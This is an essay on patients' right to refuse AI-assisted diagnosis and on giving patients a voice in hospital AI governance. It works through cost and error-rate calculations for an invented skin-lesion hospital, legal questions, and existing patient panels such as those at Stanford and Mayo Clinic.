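*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* separates two claims that patients usually make when they say "no AI". The negative claim is to keep the technology out of their care, and it is strongest when it protects their privacy or stops software from making an important decision about them. The positive claim is for the hospital to supply staff and time for an alternative, which is harder to justify. At the invented skin-lesion hospital, leaving a photograph out of the program requires no extra resources, but replacing the program takes a dermatologist's time. Staff should answer the two claims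 separately, because they can nearly always grant the first even when they have to limit the second.

### Arguments against a right to refuse

Some people would not require doctors to get patients' permission to use AI. A patient in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023), a study of stroke care, said, "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers." A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use and have to change it if the patient objects.

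Comparing software to a suture is reasonable, but it doesn't show that patients should have no say. Suppose a surgeon plans to use a suture made from cattle gut, and the patient's religion forbids products from cows. A considerate surgeon would use a synthetic suture if it held as well, but she could reasonably refuse if the only alternative was likely to fail. The patient's claim depends on how good the alternative is and what it costs, and the same seems true of software.

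In Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops, pathologists and developers objected, as Hatherley does, to treating AI as special. Legal and ethical experts added that "The NHS is not designed for choice", and that offering a choice of method could even be unethical when the money might be spent on treating someone else. Others replied that leaving people who distrust AI with no other option could also be unethical.

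The argument from scarcity is the strongest of these, but it applies only to refusals that use additional scarce resources. If a woman will see a dermatologist anyway, scarcity is no reason to run the program on her photograph against her wishes.

Another argument is that once AI is a normal part of medicine, patients who come for treatment have implicitly agreed to it. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* rejects this, because hospitals could create the norm by using AI without asking anyone and then cite it as proof of consent. That seems right, since a practice can be common, and even good, without patients having agreed to it.

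Patients tend to want the option to opt out of AI. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held focus groups with 87 people, who thought patients should be able to opt out if they felt strongly. Most participants in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) also wanted an opt-out, but many preferred AI if it could find disease that might otherwise be missed. These answers suggest that far fewer people would use an opt-out than want one, and the burden of offering it depends on how many use it.

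### Emergencies

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital at night, unconscious, after a suspected stroke. Software can read his brain scan in two minutes, but the nearest radiologist needs forty. His wife says that he distrusts AI. The team should use the software, because brain tissue dies while they wait and he can't say whether his distrust extends to this situation.

Patients still have a say in an emergency department. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* accepts that asking for consent can delay urgent treatment, but warns against assuming that safety automatically overrides autonomy. A woman with a broken wrist can wait half an hour for a doctor to read her X-ray. Even a stroke patient may be awake and able to decide. If so, the team should tell him in a sentence or two how the delay could harm him, and accept his answer. If a radiologist is already in the room, the hospital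 loses little by honouring his known wishes, even when he is unconscious.

The exception should end with the emergency. When the man wakes up, someone should tell him that software read his scan and ask what he wants for the next one.

### Patients who can't decide, children and divided families

In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to act in the best interests of an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, and to consider his past wishes, values and beliefs. His relatives' opinions of AI matter mainly as evidence of his own. For example, a man with advanced dementia may have a changing mole on his scalp, a daughter who wants no AI, and a son who wants the quickest answer. Staff should ask both of them what their father used to say about such things. They should also consider how each option would affect him. A nurse could photograph the mole at his care home, whereas a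 trip to a crowded clinic might terrify him.

A participant in the stroke study compared consent to AI with organ donation, where people can record their wishes in advance and change them later. A register of people who want no AI would cost little to run and would settle some family arguments. But an entry made in 2026 would be weak evidence of what the person would want from software in 2036, and someone who wrote "no AI" with a chatbot in mind may not have considered software that reads brain scans. English law makes some advance refusals of treatment binding, but probably not refusals of software that reads a scan, so staff should give such an entry weight without treating it as final.

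*Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* points out that teenagers may be comfortable with AI when their parents are not. Suppose a 15-year-old wants an AI program to assess her mole this week and her father objects. In England, a child under 16 can consent to her own treatment if she understands well enough what it involves, so the clinic may be able to go ahead. If she refuses the AI assessment but her parents consent to it, the clinic should usually book a dermatologist, since overruling her would gain little.

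Parents have less freedom to refuse AI for a small child than for themselves. English courts let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood but regularly authorise transfusions for their children. By the same reasoning, parents shouldn't be able to refuse the only prompt test for a dangerous disease because they dislike the technology. Their concern about privacy deserves more respect, because a company might keep the child's photograph for decades and the child is too young to object. The hospital can offer to have the photograph deleted, as it would for an adult.

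### When no route without AI exists

Some AI is built into a service in a way that staff can't remove for one person. Many newer MRI scanners use machine learning to construct the image itself, so a patient who wanted no AI at all would need an older machine. Li and colleagues note that in some settings AI may be the only diagnostic tool available. A village clinic with no dermatologist within 200 kilometres can't offer one on request. It can tell the patient that she may use the software, travel to see a dermatologist or go without a diagnosis, and it can help with the journey if she chooses to travel.

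In other hospitals, there is no alternative to AI because managers removed it. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025) asked whether patients could still refuse if AI became the normal way to read scans and humans lost the skill. Another said that without an equally available alternative, "it's not really a right that can be enacted". A hospital that stops training people to read scans unaided may have nobody left who can do it in five years. This is a reason to consider what happens to patients who refuse AI before the hospital stops offering human readings.

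Such losses of skill are a real possibility. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* cites a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, found fewer growths when they worked without it. Singapore's National University Health System has introduced "AI-free periods" to keep staff in practice, though the head of its AI office doubts that AI inevitably weakens skills.

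Patients who refuse AI could give clinicians some of the practice they need at working without it. If 500 people a year ask for a dermatologist alone, the hospital's dermatologists assess 500 patients without the software. This practice benefits all patients when the software fails, including those who don't object to it. Participants in Richardson and colleagues' focus groups worried about such failures. The hospital should therefore not treat the whole cost of offering human-only assessments as spending that benefits only the patients who refuse AI.

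### What refusals cost

The invented hospital can estimate how much extra time refusals take. If 5% of its patients refuse, their 500 fifteen-minute appointments take 125 hours a year. If a dermatologist would otherwise have spent three minutes reviewing each patient's photograph with the software's result, those reviews would have taken 25 hours. Refusals therefore add 100 hours a year.

Refusing may also harm the patients themselves. At a prevalence of 2%, 10 of the 500 have cancer. If the AI-assisted route finds 95% of cancers and a dermatologist alone finds 85%, an average of 9.5 of the 10 cancers would be found with AI and 8.5 without it, so refusing would lead to about one more missed cancer a year.

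| What changes | Patients who refuse | Extra hours a year | Extra cancers missed among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the figures above) | 500 | 100 | 1 |
| A dermatologist alone also finds 95% | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| A dermatologist alone finds only 60% | 500 | 100 | 3.5 |
| The AI-assisted route finds only 75% in these patients | 500 | 100 | 1 fewer |
| 30% of patients refuse | 3,000 | 600 | 6 |

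Patients who refuse after hearing the figures accept a higher risk of a missed cancer for themselves, as they could by refusing an operation. But the 100 extra hours their refusals require are taken from other patients, who haven't refused anything. That time would cover 400 fifteen-minute appointments. If the hospital takes those appointments from people whose moles the software has flagged, about 62 people with cancer will wait longer. Postponing routine check-ups of healed scars instead would harm hardly anyone.

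The hospital could also pay for more of a dermatologist's time. At an assumed £150 an hour, the 100 hours would cost £15,000 a year, or £1.50 for each of the 10,000 patients. A hospital that can hire the dermatologist would find it hard to argue that this is too much. The objection is much stronger if the hospital can't hire one at any price.

At a 30% refusal rate, the hospital needs over a third of a dermatologist's working year and could reasonably limit the number of human-only appointments. It could give priority to patients with dark skin, since they have a clinical reason to refuse. If the AI-assisted route found only 75% of cancers in these patients, as in the fourth row, refusing would be safer for them. The hospital should also find out why so many people distrust the service.

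Managers may want to close the human route to protect patients from the extra missed cancer. Whether this works depends on the share, *p*, of patients refusing the software who would go without any assessment if they couldn't avoid it. If the rest accepted the software, the hospital would find 9.5 × (1 − *p*) of every ten cancers among these patients with the route closed, against 8.5 with it open. Closing the route would therefore miss more cancers if *p* were above about 10.5%. If a dermatologist alone found only 60% of cancers, that threshold would rise to about 37%. The hospital can get an idea of *p* by asking patients who refuse the software what they would do if it had no dermatologist to offer, though some will exaggerate.

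### When the software is much better

A dermatologist may hesitate to offer a method she knows is worse, partly because she fears being sued. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) suggests that failing to use high-performing AI could one day breach a doctor's duty of care. If so, a doctor might feel safer turning away a patient who is reluctant to have AI used than assessing that patient without it.

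In negligence cases, English courts usually ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did, and whether that view is logically defensible. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that better average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to use a program. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular one, and good overall results can hide worse results for a minority. Berz thinks the duty arises only when regulators have approved the program, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. A doctor who still doesn't use it must then explain why. A patient's informed refusal could be a good enough reason, though general unease would not. No court has yet tested this account, but a dermatologist who explains the difference in accuracy and records the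 patient's decision should be in a much better position than one who simply prefers her own judgment.

At some point, a diagnosis made without the program must be too poor to offer. If a dermatologist alone found only 30% of cancers, telling a patient that her mole looked harmless would mean little and might stop her from coming back. The dermatologist could properly decline to give an all-clear on that basis, but could still offer something useful without the program, such as a biopsy of any mole that had changed. A dermatologist who finds 85% of cancers alone has no such reason to turn the patient away.

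The same accuracy figures lead some ethicists to argue for a right to have AI used. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, start from the international human right to the highest attainable standard of health. That standard rises as medicine improves, which is how vaccines became something governments ought to provide. Prince and colleagues argue that governments may likewise have to provide medical AI where it substantially improves care or access to care, at a reasonable cost. In rural areas with few radiologists, for example, software that diagnoses a narrowed spinal canal from scans could get patients to a specialist much sooner.

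This is mainly a duty on governments, and it is conditional because it has to compete with other uses of the money. It covers a class of tools, just as a right to vaccination doesn't entitle anyone to a particular brand. If a patient demands that the invented hospital buy a better program, the hospital can therefore refuse on the same grounds as it can refuse a demand for a human. Her claim is much stronger if the hospital already owns the program and leaves it off for no good reason, because using it would cost almost nothing.

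Prince and colleagues' argument is also compatible with a right to refuse. A right to receive something doesn't normally oblige a person to accept it. For example, people with a right to vaccines can usually decline them. When a program helps most patients but works less well for some groups, Prince and colleagues treat the availability of a non-AI alternative as one factor in whether that is acceptable. By that standard, a hospital that removes the alternative makes its software harder to justify for patients with dark skin.

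### A procedure for difficult requests

A hospital can work through a difficult request in five steps.

1. Look for a reasonable alternative. Once staff know which uses of AI the patient objects to, they should switch off any that they can. An alternative is reasonable if a responsible clinician would offer it to someone for whom the software was unsuitable, even if it is less accurate.
2. Work out who bears the cost. If only the patient takes on more risk, explain the risk and respect her choice. If other patients would wait longer, estimate how many and how sick they are, and look for the time elsewhere before saying no.
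3. Ask whether anyone could undo the harm. A patient who waits two weeks for a dermatologist can change her mind next week, but a stroke patient can't get the lost hour back. The less reversible the harm to others or to a patient who can't decide, the stronger the case for using the software.
4. Establish who decides for the patient. A capable adult decides for herself. For anyone else, staff need to know who has legal authority and what the patient wants or used to want.
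5. If the answer is still no, give the patient what the hospital still owes her. She should hear the real reason, politely and in time to go elsewhere, and learn how to complain. Staff should record what she asked for, any reasons she gave, what they agreed to and what they couldn't do.

Often the right answer is a partial yes. Suppose a man needs a biopsy and wants no AI involved. The invented hospital's laboratory has replaced its microscopes with a scanner that uses AI to sharpen the image, and a separate program then marks suspicious areas for the pathologist. The laboratory can switch off the second program but can't work without the first. The hospital could write to him:

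> A pathologist will read your whole slide with the cancer-detection program switched off. We can't avoid the software in the scanner, because the laboratory has no other way to look at your sample. We can send your sample to the hospital in the next city, which still uses microscopes, but the result would take about three weeks longer. Your dermatologist advises against waiting because your mole has grown quickly. If you think we have got this wrong, you can call the number below.

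Hospitals can abuse the first step by declaring too quickly that no alternative exists. An inspector can test the claim by asking what staff do when the software fails. If dermatologists then see the patients themselves, the hospital does have an alternative. If that alternative is too expensive to offer every day, the hospital should say so and show its figures.

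## Giving patients a part in governance

A patient who refuses the software, or asks a human to check its result, can change only her own care. Other people decide which software the hospital buys, how many errors to accept and when to switch the software off. At the invented skin-lesion hospital, those decisions affect all 10,000 patients a year, few of whom will ever hear about them.

### Decisions that a consultation can't settle

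One patient might accept any number of unnecessary appointments to avoid a missed cancer, while another might dread biopsies, and the program's single threshold can't suit both. A single dermatologist is also unlikely to notice when the program should be withdrawn. Even if it missed twice as many cancers, each of ten dermatologists would see only about two more missed cancers a year.

Some decisions never come up in a consultation, so patients have no chance to object to them there. *Who Watches the Machines?*, a blog from the NHS support organisation Midlands and Lancashire CSU, notes that the Royal Free hospital trust in London shared 1.6 million identifiable patient records with the AI company DeepMind without properly informing the patients.

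Committees also determine which decisions are left to patients. The American Hospital Association (2026) describes a hospital AI committee that decided how much consent doctors need before recording a consultation, and made sure that patients could opt out or use another process where necessary.

### Informing, consulting, voting and stopping

A hospital that says it "involves" patients may only inform them of its decisions. Another may consult them before deciding, give some of them votes, or let them stop a system that managers want to keep.

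The differences between these arrangements show when patients and managers disagree. Suppose the software company offers an update that it has hardly tested on dark skin, and everyone on the hospital's patient panel wants to wait. If the hospital only informs them, they read about the update in a newsletter. If it consults them, the medical director listens but may install the update anyway. If two of them have votes on a committee of 15, they can lose by 13 to 2. If they can block the update, the hospital has to wait for the test results.

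A vote may therefore give patients little more influence than consultation would. For decisions about acceptable errors, the hospital could require approval from a majority of the patient members as well as a majority of the whole committee. Or it could require the committee to answer each patient's objection in writing before the launch, which takes very little work and makes objections harder to ignore. Patients don't need this much power over decisions where they have no special claim, such as the file format for the photographs.

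### What patients can contribute during the life of a tool

Patients may be most useful before the hospital chooses a product, when they can still question which problem it should solve. If patients mind the wait for biopsy results more than the wait for a first appointment, software that reads photographs is the wrong purchase. To raise this in time, they need to see the waiting-time figures and join the discussion before the hospital invites bids.

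Strange and Davis, who co-chair a working group on participation in health AI, point out in *Participation is The Medicine For AI Healthcare* that companies choose the software's data sources, performance thresholds and goals long before a health service buys it. They see the purchase contract as a way to win back some influence. Buyers can insist on transparency, independent validation, incident reporting and a right to leave. The invented hospital should also insist on being able to adjust the threshold, because otherwise its patients could vote for fewer missed cancers and the hospital could not comply.

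Patients can change a design considerably if developers ask them early. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 11 people who had lived with heart failure. They discussed a tool to help emergency doctors decide whether a patient could safely go home. After preparing online, the patients worked in two groups for two days. Both groups redesigned the tool to address the patient. They also wanted it to consider the whole person, let patients control how much explanation they saw, and withhold any prediction it couldn't make reliably.

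The agreement between the groups suggests that these ideas didn't come from one persuasive person, though all 11 had the same preparation. The last request would matter a great deal at the skin-lesion hospital, because a program that withheld unreliable results would give no label for many patients with dark skin and would send them to a dermatologist. The groups also preferred a description of the risk and what to do about it, rather than a number. A hospital that wants to tell flagged patients that 15 or 16 in 100 of them have cancer therefore has good reason to try the wording on patients first.

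During testing, patients can find out whether the service around the software works. In *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, Price and Von Raesfeld (2026) warn that earlier detection without earlier care only leaves people anxious for longer. They want patients to help set alert thresholds, test prototypes and judge how alerts fit into clinical work. Three patients at the invented hospital wouldn't need to know anything about machine learning to ring the number in the discharge letter late on a Friday and report what happened.

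Patients' votes matter most at the approval stage. Before voting, patients need to see how many missed cancers and false alarms to expect, in whole numbers and broken down by age and skin colour, with at least a week to read the figures. They also need someone who doesn't work for the company to answer their questions.

A committee has to keep monitoring an AI system after its launch. The American Hospital Association lists performance measures, incident reports, a yearly re-evaluation and a review after each major upgrade. Patient members should see all of these, along with the hospital's log of refusals and requests for review. They may notice a pattern that managers miss, such as several patients ringing about a bleeding mole and giving up because nobody answered.

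It is best to agree before launch on what would make the hospital withdraw the software. The invented hospital expects about 5 missed cancers a quarter, so it could promise to suspend the program after any quarter with 10 or more. Chance alone would produce such a quarter about once in eight years. If the true rate of missed cancers doubled, the rule would have a 54% chance of triggering a suspension in the first quarter and about a 79% chance within two. But missed cancers often come to light months later, so even a good rule will lead to a late suspension. The panel also needs to know whether the dermatologists have enough spare time to see patients without the program. If they don't, a suspension would just lengthen the queue.

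Patients who can't afford to do all this work unpaid will stay away. Paying a panel of 12 members £25 an hour for ten meetings a year, at five hours per meeting including the reading, would cost the hospital £15,000 a year. Strange and Davis add that language, disability, immigration status and fear of retaliation can keep people out. A patient who depends on a clinic for treatment may well hesitate to criticise it in front of her own consultant.

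### Panels, boards and juries

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, runs one of the better documented patient panels. Ten volunteers joined in autumn 2024, according to *Patient Partner Panel*, a page by HEAL-AI, the Stanford laboratory that assesses the ethics of proposed AI tools. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) puts the number recruited at 14. The volunteers came from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families. The laboratory trained them in the basics of AI and pays them for their time.

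For each assessment, four members receive a plain-English account of what the tool does, why its proposers want it and what is known about its performance. They then join a moderated video call to discuss what could go wrong and what they would prefer. Ethicists analyse the transcript, add what clinicians and developers have told them, and draft a report, to which all panel members can suggest revisions. The findings then become part of a wider evaluation that also covers the tool's usefulness, fairness and cost, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*.

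Stanford consults patients with unusual care, but HEAL-AI's account doesn't mention giving them a vote or a veto. Their views pass through the ethicists and then the wider evaluation before reaching whoever makes the decision. Stanford Health Care tells the public that patients' input helps "guide decisions" about AI tools, which is a fair description.

Mayo Clinic has a standing board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on AI, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers, clinicians and managers bring their projects to the board, which has written its own framework for judging them. A separate Mayo board assesses whether a technology is suitable for clinical use.

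A British example goes somewhat further. In a guest blog for Understanding Patient Data, two NHS patients and a colleague describe a committee that oversees proposals to develop and use AI at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare. Patients belong to the committee alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts, so they are present when it reaches its view.

Citizens' juries bring in people with no tie to the hospital. A jury hears evidence for several days, questions witnesses and makes a recommendation, as two juries did on accuracy and explanation in AI. Jurors can consider a hard question in far more depth than survey respondents can. But juries normally disband afterwards, and the body that commissioned them can disregard their recommendations.

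The Light Collective, an American group of patient advocates, works from outside hospitals. It gathered 12 experienced advocates, who met every two weeks from December 2023 to June 2024 and wrote seven "Collective AI Rights for Patients" (Ostherr, Huang and colleagues, *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum*, 2025). Hospitals did not choose these members and cannot dismiss them, but they also don't have to listen to them. Ostherr and colleagues suggest that the patient advisory committees that many hospitals already have could discuss the seven rights alongside local concerns.

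Nobody seems to have counted how many hospitals have patients on their AI committees. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes patients as "largely excluded" from governance in American healthcare organisations. The closest figures come from *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, a survey of 36 American research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres, while patients and community representatives took part significantly less often.

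Many hospitals may have no established AI governance committee for patients to join. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (2025) reports that 88% of 233 American health systems surveyed used AI, but only 17% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. Massachusetts is the only American state that requires acute hospitals to have patient and family councils, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Patient and Family Advisory Councils in Massachusetts* (2025). Hospitals there could put AI on the agenda of their existing councils.

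### Whether patients have changed any decisions

The best evidence so far is reports from people who run or sit on these bodies. After a year of the Stanford panel, Mello, the laboratory's other director and two patient members wrote that patients with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in clinical workflows. *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026), by the health news organisation STAT, gives a similar impression. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes it as finding that patients are "reshaping tech decisions" on matters such as missed diagnoses, blood tests at night and staff who get too many alerts.

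Stanford's own summaries don't include an example of a tool that the hospital rejected, delayed or altered because of the panel. The strong claim about the panel's influence may well be true, but to judge it, readers would want to know what the hospital planned, what the patients said and what the hospital did instead.

A clearer case of a patient community finding a fault comes from outside clinical AI. Andrea Downing, a founder of the Light Collective, moderated a Facebook support group for more than 10,000 people who had had cancer or were at high risk of it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, she began to examine Facebook's tools for groups. According to Ostherr and colleagues, she found a security flaw that could have exposed the members of every closed group on the platform. Patient advocates complained to the Federal Trade Commission and found its ruling unsatisfactory.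 Downing had found the flaw without holding any official position, but she had no power to make anyone fix it.

Workshops have also changed plans at the design stage. *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset* describes a team that planned to train an AI assistant on thousands of recorded conversations between doctors and patients. A community health worker warned that "you will just teach it our old problems", and the team calls this a turning point. Like many patients, she knew how those conversations usually went, though she wasn't a patient herself.

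No study appears to compare hospitals with and without patient members on missed diagnoses, complaints or other outcomes that matter to patients. A hospital could cheaply contribute some evidence by recording each recommendation its patient members make, what it did in response and what happened a year later.

### Proposals for more power

Griffen and Owens's participatory system of governance and Zheng and colleagues' "human in power" both focus on the people who control the system rather than the person who checks an output. *Nature* published a piece in September 2026 with a similar demand in its title, *Put patients at the centre of medical AI governance*. Other proposals specify what kind of power patients should have.

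Price and Von Raesfeld recommend fully paid "patient-in-the-loop" roles on the teams that introduce AI, with "genuine voting power" over what those teams produce. A patient in this role would take part in the daily work and could object while a plan was still easy to change. But a patient who spends two years on a team may come to see the project as their own, and the hospital might then want a second patient, from outside the team, to vote on approval.

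The 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues would give communities the most power. In the summary that Pakenham-Walsh reproduced, they call for community-owned governance with authority to suspend harmful systems. This would help people whose injuries a hospital has overlooked or ignored, because they wouldn't have to persuade the managers who bought the software. It also raises the questions of who belongs to the community and who is responsible for a mistaken suspension. If a panel suspended a good program and a patient's cancer went unnoticed in the queue as a result, that patient would have as much reason to complain as one whose cancer the software had missed.

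A limited power to suspend a program could deal with much of this difficulty. Patient members might be able to suspend it for two weeks if two-thirds of them agree and they publish their reason. The hospital board could end the suspension early, but only by publishing its own reasons. Patients would get time and attention for their concern, and the board would remain answerable for the service.

A national body could support patients whose local hospital has little expertise. *Towards a Multi-Stakeholder process for developing responsible AI governance in consumer health*, which draws on four months of discussion among nearly 200 people, recommends a Health AI Consumer Consortium to represent patients. The British government has accepted the recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you*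 (2026) says they could strengthen patients' opportunities to have a say in how AI is used. "A say" could mean anything from a survey to a vote, so patient organisations have good reason to press for details while officials decide how to implement the recommendations.

| Arrangement | What patients can do | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| A notice or newsletter | Read what the hospital has decided | Informed |
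| Stanford's panel | Discuss a tool before launch and suggest changes to the ethics report | Consulted |
| Mayo Clinic's board | Question project teams and advise leaders | Consulted |
| Citizens' juries | Hear evidence and make a recommendation | Consulted |
| The Light Collective | Publish principles and campaign for them | None within a hospital |
| The AI Centre's committee | Review proposals as members | A share in the committee's view |
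| Team roles proposed by Price and Von Raesfeld | Vote on what the team produces | Voting |
| Community-owned governance, as proposed in the *Lancet* | Suspend a harmful system | Able to stop it |

The last two rows are proposals. The existing arrangements nearly all stop at consultation.

### Objections and replies

Some people in the field doubt that involving patients is worth the trouble. In March 2024 the patient advocate Grace Cordovano, one of the Light Collective's 12, heard a physicians' panel say that transformation with AI "is easier without patients". She felt insulted, and said in Health Populi's *Clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients* (2024) that the health system must recognise patients as "end-users and co-creators of AI". Leaving patients out probably does mean fewer objections before launch, but the hospital will hear many of the same objections afterwards,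 when changing the software costs more.

Tokenism is the more common problem. Strange and Davis complain that organisers often involve people only after the decisions have been made. An inspector can check for this by comparing the date patients first saw a proposal with the date of the contract. She can also check which of their recommendations the hospital accepted. If it has reworded five leaflets at patients' request but never changed a threshold, a purchase or a launch date, patients have influence only over inexpensive changes.

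Patient members may also differ from other patients. The council members whom Stein and colleagues surveyed were nearly all white. Drawing members by lot would help, but it would often leave out small groups of patients. If 2% of the skin-lesion hospital's patients are older women with dark skin, a randomly drawn panel of 12 would include none of them 78% of the time. To hear from them, the hospital would have to reserve a seat or consult them separately. Representation matters more as patients gain power, because an unrepresentative group that gives advice may fail to mention a problem, but one that votes can impose its own tolerance for risk on everyone else.

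Others object that patients lack the expertise. Stein and colleagues' council members, for example, rated their understanding of how developers build AI models at 2.71 out of 5. Training can raise this, and some of Stanford's members had long careers in computer science. But the most important questions for a panel, such as how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found, aren't technical. A radiologist can explain what a false alarm leads to, but has no more right than a patient to decide how bad that is.

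Patients who lack expertise depend on whoever briefs them, which makes it easier for the hospital to capture the panel. According to STAT, Stanford "handpicked" a panel member, Eric Gries, who had cared for his wife and later his brother-in-law through heart transplants. His experience is valuable, but a hospital that chooses the members, pays them and writes the explanations could end up with a panel that rarely opposes it, even if nobody intends this. Mello told STAT that clinicians and managers at Stanford easily "fall in love with technological solutions", and patients who attend for years may do so too. Fixed terms, members nominated by outside patient groups and a right to publish disagreement would reduce the risk. An independent briefing also helps, and hospitals that can't afford one could start with the sample reports and templates in HEAL-AI's *Resources*.

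Mello and colleagues report that their panel works "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". They helped create the panel, so they aren't neutral, but a single video call with four people needn't take long. A committee that meets every three months could delay a useful tool much longer. Staff should never have to wait for the panel before switching off a dangerous program or fixing a security flaw. They can act at once and explain their decision at the next meeting.

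### Choosing an error rate for the skin-lesion tool

Suppose the invented hospital asks its patient panel whether to make the software more cautious. The change would raise sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lower specificity from 90% to 85%.

| Per 10,000 patients a year | Present setting | More cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 980 | 1,470 |
| All flagged patients | 1,160 | 1,660 |
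| Chance that a flagged patient has cancer | 15.5% | 11.4% |

With the new setting, the hospital would find 10 more cancers and frighten 490 more healthy people, or 49 for each extra cancer. A panel that prefers this setting is judging a missed cancer to be at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. People don't normally think about this trade-off in numbers, so members should first hear from someone whose cancer a hospital missed and someone who had a biopsy because of a false alarm.

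Panel members should also ask which cancers the hospital would find. Many skin cancers grow slowly and rarely spread, while melanoma can kill. If only 2 of the 10 extra cancers were melanomas, there would be 245 false alarms for each melanoma found early. The number of false alarms for each extra cancer also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. At the 6% that NICE gives for urgent referrals, the same change in accuracy would cause about 16 false alarms for each extra cancer found, so a panel shouldn't copy a threshold from a hospital with different patients.

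Each member could then write down, before any discussion, the largest number of false alarms she would accept to find one more cancer. Suppose nine members answer 5, 10, 20, 30, 60, 100, 100, 200 and 500. Five of them would accept 49, a narrow majority for the new setting. If the company later offered an even more cautious setting, with 98 false alarms for each extra cancer found, only four would accept it. The panel could discuss the answers and vote again, and the hospital should keep the written numbers to use when judging the next version of the software.

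It is normal for patients' answers to differ this much. In a survey that Schwartz and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2000, 63% of American women thought 500 or more false alarms for each life saved by breast screening was reasonable, and 37% would have tolerated 10,000 or more. The panel shouldn't use these numbers, because the women were thinking about deaths and a missed skin cancer is usually less serious. But a hospital that assumes patients want as few false alarms as possible may be badly wrong.

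The four who voted against might change their minds if a false alarm were less unpleasant, for example if it meant waiting two days for a dermatologist rather than two months. The panel can ask for shorter waits as well as a different threshold.

The new setting sends 500 more people a year to the dermatologists. If they can still see only 1,160 a year, the queue will grow by 500, and after a year a newly flagged patient will wait about 22 weeks. The 190 people whose cancers the software found will wait in the same queue as the false alarms. The panel should therefore approve the change only if the hospital also pays for another 125 hours of dermatologists' time a year, or £18,750 at £150 an hour.
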